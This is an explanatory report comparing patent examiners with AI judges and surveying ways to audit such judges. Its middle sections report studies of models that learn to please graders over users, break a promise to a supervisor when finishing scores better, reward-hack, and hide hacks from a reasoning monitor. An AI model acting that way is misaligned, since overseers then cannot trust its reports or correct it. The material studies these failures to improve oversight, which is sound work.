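Applicants may also influence who examines their applications. Barber and Diestre (2022) argue in *Can firms avoid tough patent examiners through examiner-shopping?* that the patents an applicant cites affect the choice of examiner. They found that companies time some citations in a way that makes a lenient examiner more likely, mainly when the companies have a lot to gain and little risk of a lawsuit.

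Citations could still affect which group of examiners receives an application, because supervisors who assign applications by serial number do so within a technology subclass. Righi and Simcoe find that similar texts tend to reach the same examiner, which also leaves room for applicants to steer their applications. Barber and Diestre warn that weaker patents tend to accumulate in fields with few legal challenges as a result of such steering.

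A trained model could learn to do something similar if its developer sends outputs to different judges based on content. Training would then reinforce any content that tends to reach a lenient judge.

Attempts to impress an examiner can also backfire. Zhao, Zhang and Peng (2026), in *Unintended Negative Impacts of Promotional Language in Patent Evaluation*, counted uses of 135 promotional adjectives, such as "groundbreaking," in 2.7 million US applications filed from 2010 to 2023. When the share of promotional words was one percentage point higher, the chance of a grant was 3.72 points lower, after adjusting for features of the text, the applicant and the examiner. Among matched applications, the fifth with the least promotional language had a grant rate 5.5 points higher than the fifth with the most.

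Promotional language was associated with fewer grants in seven of eight broad fields. In electricity, which includes semiconductors and communications, it was associated with slightly more. Experienced examiners were more tolerant of promotional language than new ones.

Zhao and colleagues argue that examiners are penalising good inventions, because applications with more promotional language also combined technologies in more unusual ways. That link is very weak. Applications with one percentage point more promotional language ranked only 0.37 points higher for novelty, on a scale from 0 to 100. The data are also observational, so applicants who write this way may differ from others in ways the team could not measure.

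The result resembles the restaurant experiment, in which detailed explanations made AI judges reject more correct recommendations. A producer's efforts to persuade can therefore make a judge more or less likely to accept its output. Training will tend to keep only the efforts that succeed.

### An office that can't refuse for good

A rejected applicant can file again, and the patent office can stop this by granting the patent but not by issuing another rejection. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?* (2015), proposed that this gives an overloaded office a reason to be lenient. At the time, the backlog was over 600,000 applications, and nearly 40 percent of them were repeats.

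To test the idea, they used records of 4.7 million applications over about 20 years. They compared technologies where applicants often refile, such as software and medical instruments, with technologies where refiling is rare. If overload only made examiners hasty, grant rates should rise in both groups. If the office also wanted to avoid repeat filings, grant rates should rise more where refiling is common.

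They did rise more in the first group when the office lacked the resources to keep up. The Hamilton Project's *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (2017), a summary of the pair's reform proposals, shows that the difference widened as the backlog grew between 1986 and 2010.

The legal standard does not depend on the size of the backlog, so if the applications were otherwise similar, the office must have been too lenient in the busy years or too strict in the others. The comparison does not identify which patents were invalid. The applications also may not have been similar, since a boom in software could lengthen the backlog and change the quality of software applications. Frakes and Wasserman ran further checks for changes in the law and in the mix of applications.

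Fees give the office a second reason to grant patents. In fiscal 2016, an examination cost the office about $4,200 on average, but a large company paid only $1,600. The office made up much of the difference from fees that owners pay only after a grant. According to The Hamilton Project, Frakes and Wasserman's earlier research indicates that the office granted more patents when its budget fell short, favouring technologies whose owners usually renew and large companies that pay full fees.

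One proposal would have applicants pay the full cost of examination in advance, abolish the fee for issuing a patent, and allow each applicant only one repeat filing. The limit would hurt inventors in fields like biotechnology, who often need several rounds to work out what their patent should cover. When the office tried to limit repeat filings in 2007, critics questioned whether it had the authority.

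A developer can face the same pressure to loosen the standard, because each output that an AI judge rejects may require another attempt and another judgment.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a judge passes an unsound item 10 percent of the time. If the producer can resubmit it, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of at least one pass in n attempts is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

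where f is the chance of a false pass on each attempt. With f at 10 percent, five attempts give 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. A judge that is right nine times in ten about unsound items will therefore let through two in five of them.

Attempts are rarely independent, because some faults are harder to see than others. The table compares three judges that each pass 10 percent of unsound items on the first attempt.

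| Attempts | Every unsound item has a 10% chance each time | Half have a 20% chance each time, half never pass | One in ten always passes, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 10% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 50% | 10% |

A producer gains less from resubmitting an item when the judge tends to give the same verdict each time. Repeat patent applications usually go back to the same examiner, so their results are probably far from independent. Resubmitting helps more when an AI judge's verdicts vary between runs, as MiniMax M2.5's did in the restaurant study.

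Applicants seldom resubmit the same text, though, but amend it in response to the examiner's written reasons. Often this removes the fault, which is the purpose of examination, but an amendment can remove only what the examiner noticed. If such changes raise the chance of a false pass from 10 percent on the first attempt to 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent on the next four, the chance of at least one false pass in five attempts is 68 percent.

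Consistency also doesn't protect against a producer that submits different items. The judge in the last column always passes the same tenth of unsound items, so the producer will need about ten varied attempts on average to find one of them. It can then make more like it, all of which will pass.

### Why the highest scores attract errors

A score reflects both an output's quality and the judge's error. Anyone who selects the highest-scoring outputs will therefore get ones that are unusually good, ones the judge overrated, or a mixture. The mixture depends on how strongly they select.

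Suppose an AI judge scores most outputs accurately, from 0 to 9. One output in 10,000 is excellent and deserves a 10. One in 1,000 is bad, but the judge misses its fault and also gives it a 10. A developer who picks the highest-scoring of 10 outputs will see a 10 only about 1 percent of the time, so the judge usually helps by finding the best of ten ordinary outputs. A developer who picks from 10,000 can expect about eleven outputs with a 10, about ten of them bad, so the same judge does harm by usually leading the developer to a bad output.

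Reinforcement learning is a strong form of selection that makes a model's high-scoring outputs more likely, whatever the reason for their scores. The model does not need to intend anything or know that a judge exists.

OpenAI researchers reported this pattern in 2020. They trained a model to write summaries using a reward model, an AI judge that had learned to predict which summaries people prefer. People liked the summaries better after the model had a little of this training but less after it had much more, even though the reward model predicted they would like them more. Ye and Benton's experiment with research plans had a similar result.

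Applicants learn from their judges far more slowly than trained models do. The success rates of the least and most promotional applications differ by 5.5 percentage points. If about 70 percent of applications succeed, a law firm would need roughly 1,100 applications of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. It might wait years for the decisions, while the law and the examiners changed. A training run can use the same unchanging judge to score many times that number of outputs, so even a slight bias in the judge can shape the model. Patent data may therefore understate how thoroughly a trained model will exploit a judge's errors.

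### Models that act on what the grader rewards

Reinforcement learning might also teach a model the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues its developers' intentions will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

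The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer another. The second copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

grader gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B − rate of style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A

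A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The users' opposing preference is necessary because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that users want the same thing. In other versions, the documents describe a conflict between the grader and either the developer's leadership or a fictional European law.

To check the method, the team trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the developer. The method identified the right party in most tests, but the model trained to please users still slightly favored the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The team attributes this to incomplete training.

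They then applied the method to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap grew as training went on. The gaps between other parties, such as users and the developer, changed comparatively little.

Another test, of honesty, had the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then made the task impossible to finish without it. According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a late version of the model broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and the developer wanted honesty. With those beliefs reversed, the rate was 9 percent. For an early version, the rates were 40 and 24 percent. A second honesty test showed a similar pattern.

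This is good evidence that the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning always has this effect, because the stages came from a single run and the increase was small or uncertain in two of the four main sets of coding tasks. Later versions might also have absorbed the documents better, which would strengthen an existing preference. Højmark and colleagues examined this and other explanations and concluded that none could account for the change.

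They also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack, or get high scores by cheating on the task. In one, based on gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In another, based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2.

A reward-seeking model could exploit errors that it never encountered in training. Anthropic researchers showed that this is possible by deliberately training a model to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. The model then exploited errors that they had left out of its training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a replication for testing methods of detecting such models.

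Replacing a faulty judge only partly solves the problem, because a reward-seeking model may follow the new judge's preferences instead. The patent data has no exact parallel, but an experienced applicant who knows how little time examiners have can use that knowledge with any examiner.

### When the judge also scores the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a judge can read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by accident, to this reasoning. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions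 that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If the 26 percent increase reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Anyone who tracked only the terms would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

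The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A model's written reasoning may be misleading even when training leaves it alone. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that openly available models consistently learned to reward-hack in its experiments. When the training included a standard penalty for drifting too far from the original model, they still hacked, but their written reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem.

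## Where correct answers come from when people cannot check

To find out whether a trained model is exploiting an AI judge's errors, a developer needs some verdicts more reliable than the judge's. Studies of patent examiners used court rulings, Patent Trial and Appeal Board (PTAB) decisions and foreign patent offices' decisions, although all of these are sometimes wrong. For superhuman outputs, more reliable verdicts can come from formal proofs, reference answers, experiments, or people who check the work with AI help.

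### Formal proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical arguments. The user writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step fails. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked in this way all the way down to the foundations of mathematics.

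Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean*, a set of lecture notes, that readers have to trust the kernel but not whoever wrote the proof. The proof can come from a professor or from a model trained to please its grader. The kernel applies the same rules every time, whereas a human or AI judge can be hurried, lenient or impressed by good writing.

Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for most purposes. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines, according to Hales. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and is 13 million lines long. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes running the check himself. His computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

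### The statement still needs a reader

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard shows a Lean version that covers all natural numbers. In Lean these include 0, so setting a, b and c to 0 refutes it.

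That mistake does little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would not apply to any equation, and a very short proof would pass.

An expert can check a two-line statement quickly, but some statements depend on long chains of definitions. The company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Many of these define the 26 exceptional cases, called sporadic groups, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for a theorem that claims to list every case, because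 a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false, but a proof may not guard against wrong definitions in other theorems.

Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. A reader who sees Lean code beside a paper could easily assume that it covers the main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did in every case.

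A faithful statement still doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the written proof. They also show that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical writing, though this doesn't show how often translations go wrong in practice.

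The theorem is still proved despite this kind of mismatch, because the kernel checked a proof of it. But the mismatch matters to a developer who wants to grade an AI judge of written proofs. A model that translates a flawed argument into Lean may fix the flaw, and the developer would then wrongly record the written argument as sound.

During training, a model might also learn to weaken the statement it is asked to prove or add a convenient assumption. Lean's Comparator tool makes this harder by keeping the statement and the proof in separate files and listing which axioms the proof may use, but someone still has to write the correct statement.

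### When the checker has a bug

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof, produced with AI help, of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1. The disproof was wrong, but it passed both the Lean kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, by exploiting two unrelated bugs, one in each program (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the bug report, and a newer version of nanoda had already fixed its bug.

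A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had copied that part of the official design. AI judges from the same model family share blind spots of this kind, and in lean4lean's case we know how the blind spot arose.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that the main one missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI model had helped find more bugs in the Lean kernel and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson, although people found these bugs by looking for them, not because someone had submitted a false proof.

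Lean now comes with four additional checkers, as de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved it consistent, meaning it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. The software that turns the checker's code into a working program could still have bugs. To reduce that risk, a member of the Lean team used AI to translate the checker into another programming language, where the same bug is unlikely to occur.

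The new checker also shows how formal proof applies to software. A developer can prove that a program meets its specification, but someone must confirm that the specification describes what users need.

### Errors in proofs that people had accepted

The original proof of the classification took about 100 mathematicians and fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes most of these errors as minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record.

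The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification of finite simple groups. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. The team used a different argument to avoid the faulty one, according to Cureton, Ilin and colleagues in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

Expert reviewers had accepted a flawed proof of a true theorem. A developer who tests an AI judge on published proofs could therefore penalise it for correctly rejecting a flawed one, as with the faulty medical notes.

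### Reference answers

Most questions have no formal proof, so developers usually compare a judge's verdicts with an answer key. This works best when the answer is short, hard to guess and easy to compare. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished physics problems, each of which a world expert could typically solve in about a day or less. The answers are numbers, because using an AI judge to compare formulas would have added errors. One problem, for example, is to calculate how fast hypothetical particles called axions turn into light, with specific masses given so that the answer is a number.

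OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right. The team first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when the experts rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer was right in every such case.

A much larger audit found the same problem. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-examine six sets of test questions. For four of the sets, the physicists reviewed the 250 questions on which the graders had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. They attributed 143 of these failures to a faulty question or reference solution, 95 to the grader and only 12 to the model.

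Some of the faults were trivial. One grading program marked P/(3√6) wrong because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18. Other faults took an expert to notice. For example, a question about the energy of a magnetic material omitted a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four.

The audit of these four sets shares a weakness with the patent office's rechecks, because the physicists looked only at answers marked wrong. They could not have found wrong answers that the grader had accepted, so the corrected scores may be too high. But the physicists also reviewed all 50 questions in another set, CMT-Benchmark, regardless of the model's answers, and found faults in 30, so the faulty questions are not just a result of how the team chose cases.

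The better a judge becomes, the less an answer key can reveal about it. Suppose the key is wrong on a share k of items and the judge on a share e. If every verdict is pass or fail and the errors are independent, the two disagree on a share

e(1 − k) + k(1 − e)

where the first term counts the judge's errors and the second the key's. The table assumes that the key is wrong 5 percent of the time.

| Judge's true error rate | Disagreements with the key | Share of disagreements where the key is wrong |
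|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23.0% | 17% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 84% |

Treating the key as correct would make the best judge's error rate look almost six times as high as it is. Rechecking the items where the judge and the key disagree would correct most of this overestimate. It would still miss items that both get wrong, so the developer should also recheck some items where they agree.

For code, the reference is usually a set of tests. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, gives the example of a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 15 and 20, it should return 5. Passing the tests doesn't show that the code works in cases they don't cover, and tests can require details that weren't in the task description, such as the exact wording of an error message.

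Human screening does not remove all such faults. Experts screened SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real programming problems, to remove defective ones, but Ansari and colleagues note that later audits found more. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions.

A correct final answer also doesn't prove that the reasoning behind it is valid. *PHYRD* (2026), another set of physics problems, makes this point about numerical agreement. An AI judge that reviews whole derivations therefore needs a reference for the steps as well as the result.

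A developer can sometimes write a problem that no expert can solve and still know the answer, by starting from the answer. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard, so someone who chose the primes knows the answer without having to solve the problem. The one problem that Astra failed in *TheoPhysEval* was of this kind. Its author started with an equation, used it to produce a curve, and asked for an equation that would lead to that curve. The method suits only problems that are much easier to create than to solve, and an AI judge may behave differently on ordinary work.

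### Experiments and later outcomes

An experiment can settle a claim that no one could judge by reading it. If a model predicts a new alloy will survive a certain temperature, a laboratory can heat the alloy to check. Huyen points out that an outcome can also be easier to judge than the steps that led to it, since anyone can see who won a chess game but few can tell whether a particular move was good.

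The outcome is weaker evidence about any single step, because a player can win after a bad move. Other factors can also affect the outcome. Huyen notes that sales may rise because of an advertising campaign rather than better product recommendations from an AI system. A company can separate the two effects by giving the new recommendations to a random half of its customers, but it can't test a company-wide strategy this way.

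Developers often learn outcomes only for the items that the judge accepted. Suppose an AI judge reviews 1,000 research proposals and accepts 200. The laboratory runs those 200 experiments, and 120 succeed. The developer now knows that 40 percent of the judge's acceptances were wrong, but not how many of the 800 rejected proposals would have succeeded.

If the laboratory also runs 40 of the rejected proposals, chosen at random, and 4 succeed, the best estimate is that the judge rejected 80 good proposals. It would then have passed 120 of about 200 good ones, or 60 percent. With only 40 trials, the number of good proposals it rejected could plausibly be from about 20 to 190. Even a rough estimate like this is far better than none. The patent office has no such estimate for most of the applications it refuses.

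Experiments can also be too slow to be useful. A training run may use a judge's scores within minutes, while a drug trial takes years. Developers can use slow results to test a judge on a sample of old items, but by then they may have replaced the judge.

### Critique and debate

For many outputs, the only remaining source of correct answers is a person's judgment. Reaching that judgment without help takes a lot of work, even for someone capable of it. Harvard (2026) reports that an OpenAI model took 12 hours to prove a result in theoretical physics, and that four physicists then spent a week breaking down the solution, checking it by hand and writing it up.

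Even an unreliable model can make people better judges, as the first trial in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* showed. More structured methods are designed to keep people from simply believing the model.

In critique, a model lists possible faults in an output and a person checks each one. This helps when confirming a fault is easier than finding it, as it often is with code. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. The model also reported faults that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone, while catching a similar number of real ones.

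In debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge may have to follow only the argument about one disputed step. Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 60 percent of the time without a debate and 88 percent of the time after one. For AI judges, the figures were 48 and 76 percent.

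In an earlier experiment, published in 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave people arguments and counter-arguments for two answers to hard reading questions. But these people did only about as well as others who saw no arguments.

Even the successful experiment is only indirect evidence about superhuman outputs. Its judges could easily have understood the text they weren't shown, so a debater could help by quoting it. A judge who can't understand a proof may not understand a quotation from it either. Debate also assumes that at least one debater knows where the fault is. Two copies of a model that share a false belief will not expose it, and a critic built from that model will probably not mention it.

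### Specialists who rule out what they know is wrong

Some questions require knowledge from more fields than any one person has mastered. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* proposes asking specialists only to rule out answers. In the paper's example, a cardiologist can say that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is.

These partial verdicts are enough to estimate how often a model is right. Suppose each question has K possible answers, one of them correct, and a specialist rules out one of the wrong answers, chosen at random. If the model's answer is right, the specialist never rules it out. If it's wrong, the specialist rules it out with probability 1/(K − 1). So if q is the share of questions on which specialists rule out the model's answer, then

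accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × q

If there are five possible diagnoses and q is 10 percent, the model is right about 60 percent of the time, even though nobody knows the correct diagnosis in any particular case.

Partial verdicts are less precise than complete answers. With five options and an accuracy of 60 percent, a developer needs six partial verdicts to learn as much as from one complete answer. The paper also shows how to combine a few complete answers with many partial verdicts, and how to use partial verdicts to improve an AI system.

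The formula overestimates accuracy if specialists mostly rule out absurd answers, because a good model's mistakes are usually plausible. If specialists caught the model's mistakes half as often as the formula assumes, q would be 5 percent and the estimated accuracy would be 80 percent when the true accuracy was 60 percent. The developer can prevent this by picking an option at random and asking the relevant specialist about it. The method also needs a fixed list of answers, which a proof or a business plan doesn't have.

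### Combining human and AI ratings

A developer can also let an AI judge decide the cases where it is confident and send the rest to people. In fact-checking experiments in 2025, this gave better results than relying on the AI or people alone.

Dividing the work between an AI judge and people helps only if people are more accurate than the judge on the items it is unsure about. In an invented example, the judge is confident about 800 of 1,000 items and right on 95 percent of those, but right on only 60 percent of the other 200. People are right on 80 percent of both groups. The judge alone gets 880 items right and people alone get 800, but if people decide the 200 uncertain items and the judge decides the rest, 920 are right. If people are right on only 55 percent of the uncertain items, the total falls to 870, which is worse than the judge alone. This is a serious risk with superhuman outputs,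 because items that are hard for the judge may be even harder for people.

In the same experiments, people relied too much on the AI judge when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence it had found. If people copy the judge's verdict, their ratings can't be used to audit the judge.

The table sets out which sources are available for four kinds of output.

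| Output | Formal proof | Reference answer | Experiment or later outcome | People with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Decisive once someone confirms the statement | A known result can't validate a new argument | A counterexample can refute the theorem | Can compare the formal statement with the intended one |
| Code | Shows that the program meets its specification | Tests cover selected cases and may reject correct code | Faults appear in use, but only in code that someone accepted | Can often confirm a reported bug by running the code |
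| Scientific claim | Covers only the mathematical part | Available for known or unpublished results | Usually the strongest source, but slow | Specialists can rule out what they know is wrong |
| Strategic advice | Not available | Past decisions, if the model hasn't seen how they turned out | One result, partly due to luck, for the option someone chose | Often the only source before the decision |

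## Audit designs and the failures each can catch

Reliable verdicts are expensive, so a developer can get them for only a small share of an AI judge's decisions. The best way to use them depends on which failure the developer suspects. For example, a random sample is good for estimating how often the judge errs, but it won't reveal whether the judge erred because it had too little time.

### Random re-review

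The developer randomly samples both passes and rejections, and a re-reviewer judges each one again without seeing the first verdict. The re-reviewer should use the best available source of correct answers, such as a formal proof or an experiment.

If 1 percent of passed outputs are bad, re-reviewing 299 randomly chosen passes gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad output, provided the re-reviewer never misses one. The chance that n passes include no bad outputs is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5 percent when n is 299. A re-reviewer who catches half of the bad outputs must check 598 passes for the same chance, and one who catches a fifth must check 1,497.

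A catch rate of one in five is realistic. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that an AI judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of fault in agents that handled transactions. If such a judge flags very few faults, the developer can infer almost nothing about how many there are.

Re-reviewing both passes and rejections also lets the developer estimate the judge's two error rates. For example, a judge passes 7,500 of 10,000 outputs, and the developer re-reviews 300 passes and 300 rejections. The re-review finds 48 false passes and 84 false rejections. Scaling each group separately gives an estimated 1,200 false passes and 700 false rejections among all the outputs, or an overall error rate of 19 percent. Pooling the raw counts would give 132 errors in 600, or 22 percent, which is too high because rejections make up half the sample but only a quarter of the outputs.

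The scaled counts imply that 7,000 outputs were sound and that the judge passed 6,300 of them, a true positive rate (TPR) of 90 percent. It also passed 1,200 of the 3,000 unsound outputs, a false positive rate (FPR) of 40 percent. A developer who re-reviewed only the outputs the judge passed would learn that 16 percent of them were unsound, but couldn't calculate either rate.

It is tempting to re-review only the outputs that look most suspicious. A formula in *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the error rate among the outputs that nobody re-reviews:

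r = e × (1 − c) ÷ (1 − b)

Here e is the error rate among all outputs, b is the share that the developer re-reviews, and c is the share of all errors that fall in that group. Suppose 5 percent of outputs are wrong and the developer re-reviews the most suspicious tenth. If that tenth contains 40 percent of the errors, 3.3 percent of the remaining outputs are wrong. A random tenth would contain about 10 percent of the errors, so the error rate among the rest would stay at about 5 percent.

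Targeted re-review is therefore better for repairing outputs. But the developer can't know c without also sampling the outputs that didn't look suspicious, so some of the budget should go to a random sample.

Random re-review misses any error that the re-reviewer also makes. When the patent office's reviewers repeated the original examiners' searches, they missed most of the same documents.

### Randomised budgets

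To find out whether a judge makes more mistakes when rushed, the developer can compare its verdicts on the same outputs at two computing budgets. The developer can learn about the budget's effect only from outputs whose verdict changes.

Suppose that, among 1,000 outputs, the smaller budget turns 60 rejections into passes and 25 passes into rejections, raising the pass rate by 3.5 percentage points. If the budget made no difference, about 42 or 43 of the 85 changes would go in each direction, give or take about nine. The actual split is far outside that range, so the smaller budget has made the judge pass more outputs.

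Judging every output twice may require too many resources in live use. The developer can instead give each output one of the two budgets at random, but this requires a much larger sample. Each group needs roughly 1,100 outputs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 75 to 80 percent.

A patent office could also assign examiners' hours at random. If the US office had first given the extra hours of 2010 to a random half of its examiners, it could have compared them directly with the other half.

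This design can't detect errors that the judge makes at both budgets.

### A fixed test set at every update

When an AI judge's average score falls, either the system it reviews has got worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) separates the two with a fixed set of outputs that people have already scored. The current judge rescores these outputs at regular intervals, mixed in with its live work. Since the outputs and human scores stay the same, a lasting change in the gap between human and AI scores must come from the judge.

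The developer will probably check the results after every new score, which makes false alarms more likely. A standard test at the 5 percent level gives a false alarm one time in twenty, but repeating it after each score creates many more chances for one. In Li's experiment, this common practice raised false alarms in 75 percent of the runs where nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. Scores run from 0 to 1, and for each rescored output the gap is

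d = (judge's score − human score + 1) ÷ 2

A bet that the judge has become more lenient starts with a wealth of 1. After each output, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ × (d − d₀)

where d₀ is the average gap before monitoring began and λ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier results. A second bet, with the sign reversed, covers the possibility that the judge has become stricter.

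If the judge hasn't changed, each bet breaks even on average, and the chance that its wealth ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. With two bets and an alarm at 40, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 percent, however often the developer checks.

The method identified an unannounced switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash as a change in the judge in all 60 runs. When Li instead gave the judge stricter instructions, the method correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in 110 of 120 runs. These results are good but cover only two changes to a judge. Li also tested both changes on a second set of texts.

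An unchanged judge can still become less accurate when the outputs it reviews change. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) had three AI judges review code from 35 programming agents that had each tried to fix the same 250 software problems. The judges saw each problem and the proposed fix but not the software test results, which served as the correct answers.

On the same problems, judges accepted failed fixes from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed fixes from the less capable half. They also accepted more of the stronger agents' successful fixes, but that increase was smaller, so they were worse at telling the stronger agents' good fixes from bad ones. GPT-5 mini accepted between 9.5 and 90 percent of failed fixes, depending on the agent.

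The comparison is between different agents, so it doesn't prove that improving one agent would have the same effect. The software tests can also be wrong. Still, the result should seriously concern anyone who built a test set from an older system's outputs. That set is still useful for detecting changes in the judge, but measuring the judge's accuracy requires newly labelled outputs from the current system.

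A developer who relies on pass rates alone can also misjudge an update to the system under review. After one agent was updated, the share of problems it solved fell by 0.4 points, probably by chance, but its pass rate rose by 8.0 points with one judge and 9.6 with another.

### Overlapping assignment

When judges receive different outputs, a difference in their pass rates can come from the judges or from the outputs. A developer can separate the two by sending a random sample of all the outputs to every judge.

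Suppose judge X passes 80 percent of its usual outputs and judge Y passes 70 percent of its own. When both judge the same 500 outputs, X passes 76 percent and Y passes 74 percent. If the gap between the judges is about the same on all kinds of output, 2 points of the original 10-point gap come from the judges and the other 8 from differences in the outputs they normally receive.

Two judges who share no outputs can still be compared through a third. If X's pass rate is 2 points higher than Y's on one shared sample, and Y's is 3 points higher than Z's on another, X's should be about 5 points higher than Z's. This assumes that the gaps stay the same across different kinds of output, which is doubtful when the judges specialise.

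The patent office normally has no such overlap, although the parallel examinations MITRE recommended in 2021 would provide it. AI researchers often have it already, as in the *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, where three models judged the same answers.

Overlap alone doesn't show which judge is right.

### Estimating what two judges both missed

Two judges who review the same outputs can also help estimate how many errors neither of them found. Suppose judge X finds 60 errors, judge Y finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. Y found 40 of X's 60 errors, or two-thirds. If Y also finds two-thirds of all errors, and found 50, the total is

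60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75

The two lists contain 70 different errors, so about five remain unfound. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. With small numbers they often use Chapman's version, which here gives an estimated total of (61 × 51) ÷ 41 − 1 = 74.9 errors.

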